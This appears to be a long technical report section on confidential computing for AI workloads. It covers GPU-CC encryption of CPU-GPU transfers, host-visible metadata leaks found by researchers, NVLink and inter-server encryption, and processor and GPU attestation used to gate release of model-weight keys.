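To test the filter, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. With GPU-CC off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With GPU-CC on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, still returned a nonzero value. An attacker learns little from a zero, because it could mean either a hidden register or an empty address.

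Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to know what most of those 1,042 locations do. Some must serve legitimate management of the GPU, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each is for and why the host needs it. The count is a rough measure of what remains open, because a readable register that contained zero would look hidden and the program did not test which registers the host could write to. Write access could matter more than read access, since some registers change how the GPU works.

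NVIDIA closes several other routes. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that the server's management controller can read only anonymous information about the card's health, and that confidential mode disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips. It also disables the performance counters, because their readings could reveal what the GPU was doing. Developers can turn the counters back on with a special mode, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

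### A block of weights crosses the link

Suppose the CVM has decrypted a model file and is about to load one megabyte of it, about half a million 16-bit weights, into the GPU. The block is in the CVM's private memory, and the next message number for this connection is 41.

1. The CUDA library encrypts the block with AES-GCM, using message number 41 and the 256-bit key for user data travelling towards the GPU through one particular copy engine. This produces a megabyte of ciphertext and a tag.
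2. The library puts the ciphertext and the tag in the staging buffer, in shared memory. The host can read, copy or alter them there.
3. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe by direct memory access.
4. The engine computes the tag again from the ciphertext, the key and its own running count, which is also at 41, and compares the two tags.
5. If they match, the engine decrypts the block into the protected region, and both ends move on to 42.

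Results return the same way, encrypted with the key for the opposite direction. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA library collect the relevant keys and call OpenSSL, but the transfer code is closed source, so they partly inferred how user data is transferred. Their account matches the route that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe for models and data.

If the host flips a bit in the staging buffer, the tags no longer match and the transfer fails. The counters also let the GPU detect replays. If the host saves message 37, which contains an older version of some weights, and later substitutes it for message 42, the GPU checks it as number 42, gets a different tag and rejects it. The same check catches dropped or reordered messages.

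NVIDIA warns that an H100 can run out of message numbers, after which transfers fail. Each number has 96 bits, and counting through all the possible values at a billion messages per second would take about 2.5 trillion years, so the counter must occupy a much smaller part of the number. The rest may identify the command queue, since several queues can share a copy engine's keys while each keeps its own count, and two queues must never use the same number. The software can replace the keys automatically in some modes, but in August 2025 it could not yet do so on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. For that Hopper mode, NVIDIA tells users to restart the CVM when they want new keys. It also advises them to consult research on how much data a single AES key can safely protect, because an attacker on the host can store the ciphertext and try to break it later.

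Most existing programs run without changes in this mode, but NVIDIA lists exceptions. A program cannot use the functions that would give the GPU direct access to its ordinary memory, or GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data directly with a GPU. GPU-CC blocks the memory access that both features need.

### What the host can still see and change

The traffic includes weights and prompts, as well as the messages the driver needs to send commands to the GPU, find out when it has finished, and handle errors. Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the CVM and the GPU, each with its own code, and examined what someone in control of the host could read or alter on each.

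| Path | How they examined it | What is protected | What they found exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Logged the commands and decoded them with a list of 1,588 types | Contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue pointers, which the host can read and alter |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timed 4,394 transfers | Contents | Timing, which can reveal the size of a transfer |
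| Memory faults | Ran a program that caused faults on purpose | Contents of fault reports | A pointer that shows when a fault has occurred |
| Unified virtual memory | Traced the drivers' steps | Commands and signals after set-up | Queue pointers and completion signals used during set-up |
| Memory erasure | Traced the signing of commands | Commands, against alteration only | The commands themselves, and completion signals that the host can alter |
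| CUDA | Intercepted key requests and encryption calls | Unknown in detail | Unknown |

The management commands had the most serious weakness. Each command has an encrypted body and an unencrypted header, which includes a sequence number and the number of pieces in the command. When a command has more than one piece, an observer can identify its type with high accuracy. The driver and the GSP also keep pointers in shared memory that show which command comes next. By moving these pointers, the host might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands.

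Gu and colleagues count this as a possible partial loss of integrity, but do not report carrying out such an attack. The message counters may well prevent its worst effects. If the GSP keeps its own count, as Nertney and Mandakolathur say both ends of a secure channel do, a repeated command would have the wrong number and fail its check. The host would then cause only an error, which it can do in many simpler ways.

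The GSP's memory transfers leaked their timing. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was spent sending the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones but could not read their contents. Fault reports leaked even less, because faults are rare and the exposed pointer shows only that one has happened.

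Unified virtual memory lets a program use the same address for data whether it is in the CVM's memory or the GPU's, while the driver moves the data between the two. In confidential mode, the driver first uses SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of channels inside the GPU. One channel in each pair decrypts and runs the driver's commands, and the other tracks their progress. The set-up commands contain no secrets, so the driver signs them without encrypting them. It does not sign the pointers SEC2 uses to find them, so an attacker could redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands. SEC2 should reject any commands without a valid signature.

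SEC2's inability to encrypt is a bigger problem for memory erasure. When the driver frees some of the GPU's memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it with zeros, and SEC2 reports completion through an unprotected value in shared memory. The host could change that value, and the driver might then treat data as erased when it was not. The next customer still should not find the data, because the GPU's firmware wipes the memory again at every reset.

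The CUDA path matters most for language models because it carries the weights, the prompts and the commands that run the model. Gu and colleagues learned least about this path. They argue that large transfers must go through the copy engines under encryption, and that the small launch commands, which the processor would normally write straight to the GPU, must now go through an encrypted buffer. A sound design would work this way, but they could not confirm that NVIDIA's closed code does so in every case.

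None of the tests recovered any model weights or prompt text. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Someone who controls the host can learn when the driver is managing the GPU, what kinds of commands it sends and how large some transfers are, and can interfere with some of the signals that coordinate the work.

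The researchers attribute the gaps to NVIDIA having written much of the driver when the host was trusted, which meant its programmers had to adapt each path separately. They recommend encrypting the headers, pointers and signals as well as the contents. For the timing leak, they suggest making every request to the GSP take the same time or adding random delays.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper does not mention a reply. According to the paper, earlier drivers signed erasure commands with a key that they also used for other work, while the latest drivers have two keys reserved for erasure. One signs the commands. The other is for encryption and was not yet in use, which may mean that NVIDIA plans to encrypt these commands too. The paper does not link the change to the researchers' report.

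### Is the data in GPU memory encrypted?

*Confidential LLM Inference* and *CloakLM* disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. NVIDIA's documents largely settle the question, but the answer varies by product.

NVIDIA states that the H100, a Hopper GPU, runs unencrypted code on unencrypted data and does not encrypt its HBM. The company considers memory inside the GPU's package safe from "everyday physical attack tools". Gu and colleagues likewise found that GPU-CC protects this memory only with access control.

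Blackwell products use different kinds of memory. The RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips outside the GPU's package, and NVIDIA states in its 2025 release notes that traffic between the GPU and those chips is encrypted. The B200 has HBM inside the package, and for it the same notes mention only encrypted transfers through the staging buffer. NVIDIA would probably have mentioned memory encryption for the B200 too if it had it. External memory also has a greater need for encryption, because someone can reach its wiring without opening the package. *Confidential LLM Inference* may have assumed that memory encryption on the RTX PRO 6000 applies to all Blackwell products.

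Some of the confusion comes from NVIDIA. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys used to "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest that the GPU encrypts its HBM. But the mechanism they describe encrypts data entering and leaving the GPU, so they probably meant the keys for those transfers.

It is less clear whether Rubin, the newest generation, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that memory is protected on Rubin, Blackwell and Hopper but doesn't explain whether that means encryption or access control. VentureBeat reports that a Rubin rack encrypts every bus, and StorageReview adds that this applies to data in transit. Both descriptions would fit a rack that encrypts the links between chips but not the HBM.

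The H100's memory is therefore isolated but unencrypted, and the B200's almost certainly is too. Encrypting it would help against someone who opened the package and probed the wiring to the HBM. It would help much less against malicious code that got past the isolation, for instance through a flaw in signed firmware, because the GPU would decrypt the data for that code as it does for any other.

### Giving the GPU direct access to the CVM

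To use the staging buffer, software on the processor has to encrypt and copy every block. NVIDIA measured a limit of about 4 GB per second on early H100 systems. At that rate, a 140 GB model takes 35 seconds to load. Programmers also have to decide how to protect each pointer and signal that leaves the CVM, and the gaps that Gu and colleagues found were in this protection.

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO remove the need for the buffer. Once the CVM has accepted a GPU as trustworthy, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Both technologies rely mainly on two standards. TDISP sets the rules for admitting a device to a CVM and removing it. Under Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), circuits at the ends of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic and detect alterations.

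The host first requests the GPU's identity over SPDM. A trusted security manager on the processor's side, which the host does not control, checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the processor's IOMMU, the circuit that controls which memory each device may use, gives only that GPU access to the CVM's private memory. On Intel's system, a marker on each PCIe packet identifies it as part of this trusted connection.

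Many of the exposed pointers and signals could then move into private memory and cross PCIe under hardware encryption, so the driver would no longer need a separate scheme for each. Observers could still see the timing of the traffic.

Direct access requires more trust in the GPU. With a staging buffer, a faulty or malicious GPU can reach only the pages that the CVM shares. With TDX Connect, the GPU becomes part of what the CVM has to trust, and a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose private memory that was never meant for it. This makes it more important to check the firmware before admitting the GPU.

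NVIDIA has been slow to bring this to customers. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as a future option for Blackwell. It needs support from the processor, GPU, firmware and driver, and any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU has to let the encrypted traffic through. Gu and colleagues point out that early in 2026, the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 still listed the staging buffer as the only method on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers planned to add the rest in later versions.

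The staging buffer still appears to have been the normal method in mid-2026. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of confidential computing on B300 GPUs with the newer driver 595. It lists reduced bandwidth between the processor and the GPU as one cause of lost speed and does not mention TDISP. The test machine very probably used a staging buffer, because it ran Linux 6.17 on the host and 6.8 in the virtual machine, and both versions predate Linux's support for PCIe link encryption.

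## How is traffic between GPUs and between servers encrypted?

PCIe encryption covers the traffic between a processor and a GPU, but large models also send data from one GPU to another. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 GB at two bytes per weight. The B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested have 183 GB of usable memory each, so the model must be divided among several of them. Operators often divide smaller models too, because eight GPUs can read eight parts of the weights at once, which produces each token sooner. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs in hundreds of servers.

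### What each way of splitting a model puts on the wire

Tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer, needs two all-reduces (additions across GPUs) per layer. Take a model with 80 layers that represents each token as 8,192 numbers of two bytes. For each token, the sums amount to

$$80 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 2.6\ \text{MB}.$$

A 1,000-token prompt that crosses PCIe as 4 KB of token numbers therefore turns into about 2.6 GB of activations on NVLink.

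A listener who has the weights could recover the prompt from these activations by testing guesses one token at a time, as with the KV cache. A listener without the weights might still read a good deal. Serving programs commonly split the table that gives each token its starting list of numbers across GPUs, which then exchange the lookup results. In most current models, a token's starting list is the same wherever the token occurs, so this traffic resembles a substitution cipher, which a listener could break by counting how often each list appears. At the model's output, each GPU scores part of the vocabulary and passes its scores on. The highest score across all GPUs usually belongs to the next token of the answer.

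Weights are harder to get this way. The listener sees roughly each layer's inputs and outputs, and could try to train an imitation of each layer separately. This would probably work better than imitating the whole model from its answers, but the copy would still be approximate. All of this is inferred from how the software divides the work, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it with a tap on NVLink.

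Expert parallelism suits "mixture of experts" models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models that Asad and Grunseid tested, uses about 6 billion of its 229 billion weights per token. If the experts are on different GPUs, each token's activations travel to the chosen ones and the results travel back. A listener learns both the activations and which GPUs received them, and the choice of GPUs is a clue to the token.

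Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so activations pass between GPUs only where one run ends and the next begins. This produces much less traffic, but activations from a single boundary may be enough for an eavesdropper who has the weights to test guesses about the text. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs has a full copy of the model. The copies exchange nothing when they serve users, but they have to combine their gradients during training.

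Gradients mix the effects of many training examples, so it is difficult to recover any one text from a large batch, though much easier when the batch is small. In some models, the gradient for the token table is zero for every token that did not occur, so it reveals which tokens the batch contained. Someone who had an early copy of the model and knew the training settings could use later gradients to keep that copy up to date.

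Sharded training exposes the weights most, because each GPU stores only a fragment of them and collects the rest at every step. Nearly the whole model crosses each GPU's links repeatedly for months, not just when a server loads it.

### Hopper leaves NVLink in the clear

Hopper's first confidential mode allowed one GPU per CVM, and a firewall in the GPU kept other GPUs from reaching its protected memory over NVLink. NVIDIA then added a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe, which gives a single CVM all the GPUs on an air-cooled HGX board (NVIDIA's standard eight-GPU board) and the four switch chips that connect them. Data sent between the processor and the GPUs still goes through an encrypted staging buffer, but the GPUs exchange unencrypted data over NVLink.

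The rule that one CVM gets the whole board is a defence. No other customer has a GPU on the same NVLink network, and the host does not control the switches. NVIDIA also extended attestation to cover the switches' configuration. The remaining threat is mainly from attackers who can tamper with the board or the firmware of its chips.

NVIDIA announced that it had removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could therefore compromise the data. A respondent, apparently from NVIDIA's staff, confirmed this but said it would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain a device that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to fit the device, which might disturb the signals enough for the customer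 to notice slower or corrupted results.

The reply's first point is an openly stated assumption about what equipment people can get. Keeping the format secret would not help much, since Zhu and colleagues decoded undocumented GPU commands on PCIe by first running networks they knew. But they could buy a PCIe analyser. An H100 can move 900 GB per second over NVLink, counting both directions, which would fill a 64 GB recorder in 0.07 seconds. A technician with ten minutes at an open rack is very unlikely to be able to record this traffic.

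A well-funded laboratory might be able to tap NVLink. H100 modules plug into the HGX board, so an interposer could possibly fit at their connectors without anyone cutting into the wiring. A tap that disturbs the signals may still go undetected, because NVLink resends damaged data and the customer might notice only a slight slowdown. The operator who investigates the fault may also be the one who fitted the tap.

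Nertney and Mandakolathur say that interposers on PCIe and server memory should not leak data, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA evidently counts an NVLink tap as one of these attacks. Excluding it is reasonable for a company worried about a cloud provider's ordinary staff but not good enough for a developer defending against a state, so Thiergart and colleagues want encryption on every link between AI chips.

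### Would encryption have cost 3% of an H100?

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a study of hardware that could verify how developers use AI chips, estimated what NVLink encryption would take. AES with a 256-bit key puts each block through 14 rounds, and they counted four operations per byte in each round. They rounded the total of 56 down to 50, then added half as much again for the tag, which gives 75 operations per byte. All 900 GB per second counts, because a GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. They compared the result with the H100's peak rate of $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 8-bit integers:

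$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.034.$$

So the answer is 3.4%, which they give as about 3%. Keeping 56 operations instead of 50 would raise it to 3.8%.

They probably copied the wrong speed into their PCIe formula. It shows 3,000 GB per second, the speed they use for HBM, but their answer of 0.5% requires 128 GB per second, the PCIe speed they give elsewhere. The HBM result of 11% is correct, and the NVLink result is unaffected.

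A bigger problem is the peak rate in the denominator. It belongs to the H100's tensor cores, which multiply and add matrices and are of little use for AES. Ordinary AES software would use the GPU's general integer units. The H100 has 8,448 of them running at about 1.8 GHz, or roughly $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second. Even if each operation handled four bytes at once, NVLink encryption would need

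$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{4} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

operations per second, which is more than the units can do. This is a crude count, and clever programming could reduce it, but the share would be far above 3%.

Petrie and Aarne meant the 3% figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate for computing power, energy or board space. It is a plausible estimate of the chip area and power that dedicated encryption circuits would need, and perhaps too high, since such circuits are very efficient. It does not show that NVIDIA could have encrypted NVLink on existing H100s with a 3% slowdown, because the chip apparently has no encryption circuits on its NVLink ports. NVIDIA's performance argument therefore looks sound for Hopper.

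### Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs

Blackwell does have such circuits. According to a reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they encrypt and decrypt at close to the link's full speed, though Asad and Grunseid measured about 10% less bandwidth when four B200s combined their results.

Software support for encrypted NVLink came later than the Blackwell chips. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that gives one CVM up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink between them, but according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, each CVM could use only one Blackwell GPU. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. In 2026, NVIDIA listed the feature for the HGX B200 and HGX B300.

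Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain how the GPUs agree on their NVLink keys, or whether the switches hold any. If a switch decrypts the traffic, the customer has to trust its firmware. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one message to several GPUs. Separate keys for each pair of GPUs would explain this, because a GPU could not decrypt a message encrypted for another. However, multicast is also unavailable in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, which does not encrypt NVLink, so there may be another reason.

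The eight-GPU limit excludes Blackwell's largest systems, racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs. GPU-CC also needs a processor that can run a CVM, and these racks use NVIDIA's Grace. In its comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace.

### Vera Rubin extends the boundary to a rack

Vera supports confidential computing, and NVIDIA presents the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as the first rack-scale TEE. According to NVIDIA's product page, NVLink and NVLink-C2C, the chip-to-chip link between processor and GPU, make this possible at close to unencrypted speed. The trade press is clearer about what the rack encrypts. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the encrypted buses include the entire NVLink network, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that data travelling between GPUs and processors are encrypted.

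NVLink switches can add up numbers from several GPUs, but only if the numbers are unencrypted. It is less clear whether this feature works in confidential mode. If it does, the switches must hold keys, and attestation has to cover the switches. NVIDIA may instead turn the feature off, in which case the GPUs would do the addition themselves.

The first commercial deliveries of Vera Rubin racks were in August 2026, and Microsoft was the first to deploy them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reports that by November racks were also running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Oracle and Nebius. Neither article mentions confidential mode, which the operator has to turn on in earlier generations and probably in Rubin too.

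Software support is also uncertain. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a tested design for running AI services inside CVMs, list Hopper and Blackwell GPUs for the initial release but not Rubin. Customers have the hardware, but it is unclear whether they can yet turn on protection for a whole rack, or whether any have.

### From one server to the next

Outside the server or rack, data travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers. Both allow remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

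GPU-CC blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the version of RDMA that reaches GPU memory, because the network card is outside the protected boundary. As Asad and Grunseid explain, the data must instead go from the first GPU to its processor, then to the second processor, and then to the second GPU. The first GPU encrypts the data for its CVM, which decrypts them. GPU-CC does not encrypt data between servers, so they cross the network unencrypted unless something else encrypts them again. RDMA uses numbers called keys to control who may access a region of memory, but these are more like passwords than encryption keys, and InfiniBand sends them unencrypted along with the data.

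Operators can encrypt network traffic in several standard ways, usually with AES-GCM. These methods differ mainly in where encryption starts and ends, which determines who has the keys.

| Method | Encrypts between | Who normally holds the keys | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | One network port and the next | The operator, in its cards and switches | Whoever controls a card or switch on the route |
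| IPsec in the network card | Two servers' cards | The operator, in its cards | Whoever controls either card |
| PSP | Two servers' cards | The operator, in its cards | Whoever controls either card |
| Encryption by software in the CVM | Two CVMs | The CVMs | Nobody outside them |

MACsec encrypts traffic on each Ethernet cable, but each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next cable. IPsec encrypts IP packets from end to end, so switches can forward them but cannot read the contents. Google published PSP, another encryption protocol, in 2022 for networks with huge numbers of connections. The receiving network card calculates each connection's key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store millions of keys. None of these methods covers RDMA over native InfiniBand, because MACsec needs Ethernet and the other two need IP packets.

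A CVM can run IPsec in software for ordinary traffic, which keeps the keys inside the CVM. This does not work with RDMA, because the network card builds the packets. The CVM has to either give the card the keys or encrypt the data before passing it to the card.

Modern network cards are fast enough to encrypt the traffic they carry. Petrie and Aarne note that encryption circuits are common in these cards, which run at up to 800 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor, runs at the same speed and keeps different customers' traffic apart, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* lists encrypted communication across clusters among its functions. But the operator usually manages the card, so encrypting there stops someone who taps a cable but not the operator, who is the main attacker in confidential computing's threat model.

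TDISP, the standard for admitting devices to a CVM, could solve this if it covered both the GPU and the network card. Asad and Grunseid expect that GPUDirect RDMA could then work inside the protected boundary. The customer would have to trust the network card's firmware as well as the GPU's. The system they tested in 2026 did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

Even if the CVMs hold all the keys, the operator can see which servers communicate, when, and how much they send. It can also delay or drop the traffic.

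### Training across many servers

The detour through the processors matters most in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on many servers, each with eight GPUs that split one copy of the model between them. At two bytes each, the gradients come to 140 GB, or 17.5 GB per GPU. To combine gradients across servers by the usual method, each GPU sends about twice its share, or 35 GB, and receives the same amount.

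A network card running at 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second could send 35 GB in 0.35 seconds. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path between GPU and processor carried only about 10 GB per second, so the same data would take 3.5 seconds just to leave the GPU. The processor would then have to encrypt it for the network. Asad and Grunseid found that one core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, so the 280 GB from each server would occupy one core for 20 seconds, or 20 cores for one second. Training software can hide some of this delay by computing and communicating at the same time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the actual delay is unknown, but it could easily be a large part of each training step.

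The problem is milder when a trained model runs across servers. Some services read the prompt on one server and generate the answer on another, so they have to move the KV cache between them. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the 33 GB cache from the earlier example would take more than three seconds to leave the GPU.

A developer that owns its data centre can avoid most of the delay by keeping GPUDirect RDMA and encrypting in the network cards. This protects against wiretaps but gives up GPU-CC, so the host's administrators could access the model. A developer that rents servers and does not trust the operator has to accept the slower route or keep its confidential training within one server, at least until CVMs can admit network cards. Vera Rubin may raise the limit from eight GPUs in one server to 72 in one rack, but the largest training runs need many racks.

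The servers also need a way to share keys. If every pair among 1,024 servers had its own key, there would be 523,776 keys. Petrie and Aarne propose one key per sender instead. Each machine generates a random key for the data it sends, encrypts that key with the public key of each machine allowed to receive the data, and distributes the encrypted keys. It then has to encrypt the data only once to send it to many machines. A network switch can add up numbers in transit if it joins the scheme as a trusted machine with its own keys.

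The drawback is that every receiver has the sender's key, so someone who breaks into one machine can impersonate any machine that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of what they have sent, using a private key they share with nobody. Signatures would expose the forgeries but would not keep the data secret. When training is sharded across all the servers, each machine collects every fragment of the weights, so an attacker who breaks into one CVM can copy the whole model.

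## How can a remote party check what hardware and software is running?

Encrypted links protect a model only if the right machine is at the other end. A developer who rents a CVM sees only a network connection, so a dishonest operator could answer from an ordinary server running software that imitates a CVM. Attestation should expose the imitation, because a verifier checks the hardware's signed report before anyone sends a secret. The verifier is a program that the customer or a trusted third party runs. A server with GPU-CC needs two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

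### The processor's report

With AMD's SEV-SNP, each processor is given at the factory its own secret that software on the server cannot read. The processor's security firmware computes a signing key from this secret and the firmware's version numbers, so the key changes when the firmware version changes.

The verifier has to know that this key belongs to a genuine AMD processor. AMD provides a chain of certificates, each a signed statement that a particular key is genuine. AMD's root key signs the certificate for an intermediate key, which signs the certificate for the processor's key. The verifier already has a copy of the root key and checks each certificate in turn, starting from that key. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes software that downloads the chain from an AMD server. They develop Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on their combined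 data inside a CVM.

When the CVM starts, firmware measures it by computing a hash of each component. It usually combines the hashes in a chain:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th component, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The last value depends on every component and on their order, so one short number can stand for a whole operating system.

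The verifier then sends the CVM a random number as a challenge. The CVM passes it to the security firmware, which copies it into a 64-byte field of the report reserved for the CVM's data and signs the whole report. If the operator replayed an old report, the report would contain the wrong challenge. The report also contains the launch measurement, an ID for the chip, the firmware versions, and settings such as whether the host may debug the CVM. Intel's TDX works similarly, except that a small protected program, the quoting enclave, signs the report.

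The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the rest with reference values, which are the measurements the approved software should produce. In Cocos AI, each customer lists these values in a policy file that covers the firmware, bootloader and kernel.

Somebody has to keep the reference values up to date. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* says that a verifier checking a TPM, an older kind of security chip that stores measurements, may need values for every combination of firmware, bootloader, kernel and settings in a mixed fleet. It argues that most of the necessary infrastructure does not exist. Meta publishes its values for its AI glasses. According to Help Net Security's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026), Meta records every CVM image in a public append-only ledger, and the glasses will not connect if the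 server's software does not match an entry. Meta could still add a malicious image, but outsiders could see the entry.

### The GPU's report

Gu and colleagues traced the same process on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software. The verifier they examined runs inside the CVM and first collects five certificates.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that it certifies |
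|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The key that signs this GPU's reports |
| Device identity | GPU | The key that NVIDIA fused into this GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | The NVIDIA key that signs device identity certificates |
| Model | Driver | An NVIDIA key between the provisioner and the root |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root key |

The substitution in the last row prevents a compromised driver from supplying an entirely false chain. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of particular firmware, so starting different firmware produces a different key. The fused device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate.

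The verifier also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The host carries this traffic and can block it, so a verifier that treats a missing reply as approval could accept a revoked GPU. Revocation also works only if the manufacturer acts promptly. Unmitigated Risk's chronology of confidential computing notes that in 2022 some vulnerable platforms remained trusted for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

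If the certificates are valid, the verifier requests the report with a fresh challenge and checks the report's signature. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware (VBIOS). The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and checks their own certificate chain against a second, locally stored root certificate. It then compares each measurement with the allowed values in the files. The GPU fails the check if any measurement doesn't match. If they all match, the user can set the flag that lets the GPU accept work.

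### Releasing the key to the weights

A model's owner can use the two reports to decide who gets the decryption key. Confidential AI, which sells this kind of service, describes in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* a developer who licenses a model to a customer but does not want the customer to copy it. With the GPU check added, the key release could work as follows.

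1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in the customer's storage. It gives the key to a key server, along with a policy stating which software may have it. Confidential AI runs its key server inside a CVM too.
2. The customer's CVM starts and fetches the encrypted weights, which it cannot yet read.
3. The verifier inside the CVM checks the GPU's report.
4. The CVM generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It requests a processor report whose data field contains a hash of the public key and of the key server's challenge.
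5. The key server checks the processor's report against the policy. It can also check the GPU's report itself, or accept the result from step 3 because the measured software includes the verifier.
6. If both reports pass, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the CVM's public key and sends it.
7. The CVM decrypts the weights in its private memory and loads them into the GPU over the encrypted link.

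The host has access only to encrypted weights and an encrypted key. But if the key server relies on the verifier inside the CVM, the GPU check is trustworthy only if the processor's report is. Someone who could forge that report could run a CVM image without any GPU check and still receive the key.

Confidential AI had another problem because its customers use Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs in containers across many servers. The launch measurement covers the operating system and the software that starts containers, but it can't cover the containers themselves because nobody knows at launch which ones will run. Two containers on the same machine therefore have the same launch measurement, and either could request the other's key. The company had to identify each container separately, without relying on the Kubernetes control software, which the operator may run. In its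 system, a container with the right program but different command-line arguments gets the encrypted weights but not the key.

### What a valid report does not prove

A measurement identifies software but does not show whether it has flaws. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes a flaw in Contrast, Edgeless Systems' system for running containers in CVMs. The host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these tables can include small programs. Linux runs these programs with access to the CVM's memory, so a malicious host could run its own code inside the CVM.

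The measurement may also leave out something important. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the private AI service in WhatsApp and found 28 problems, eight of them serious, according to Bug's *Treba li vjerovati WhatsApp-ovim anonimnim razgovorima s Meta AI?*. The service did not measure the hardware tables, and it loaded configuration files after measurement had finished, so someone could change those files without affecting the report. It also accepted the version number that AMD's firmware reported instead of the one in AMD's certificate, so compromised firmware could have passed as up to date. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the serious problems before launch.

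In a public cloud, the provider often supplies part of the software that the report should cover. Sardar (2025) compared what AWS, Google and Microsoft let their customers verify. Only AWS let outsiders rebuild its virtual machine firmware from source code and compare the result. Only Microsoft kept the virtual TPM, which stores later measurements, inside the CVM. AWS and Google let customers fetch the hardware's signed report directly, but Microsoft did not. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wants providers to allow attestation of everything the customer has to trust, and says that confidential computing cannot secure a whole system by itself.

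A valid report does not show where the machine is, either. AMD's chip ID distinguishes one processor from another, but to locate a machine with it, the customer would need a reliable list of which chips are in which building. Location affects which laws apply to the data and the risk of a physical attack. The blog post *Move fast, make shit* points out that the cloud provider decides where each job runs. If someone has extracted the secrets from a single machine, the provider can send a chosen customer's job to that machine.

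Two valid reports do not prove that the GPU belongs to the CVM. A key server could receive a genuine processor report from one building and a genuine GPU report from another. Using the same challenge for both shows that they are recent, but not that they come from one machine. Pairing them correctly depends on software in the CVM. The driver authenticates the GPU in the SPDM handshake and shares session keys with it, and the verifier should then fetch the report from that same GPU. A CVM can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the data field of the processor's report. The hash identifies the GPU report to the key server, but the server still has to rely on the CVM's software to have obtained that report from the CVM's own GPU.

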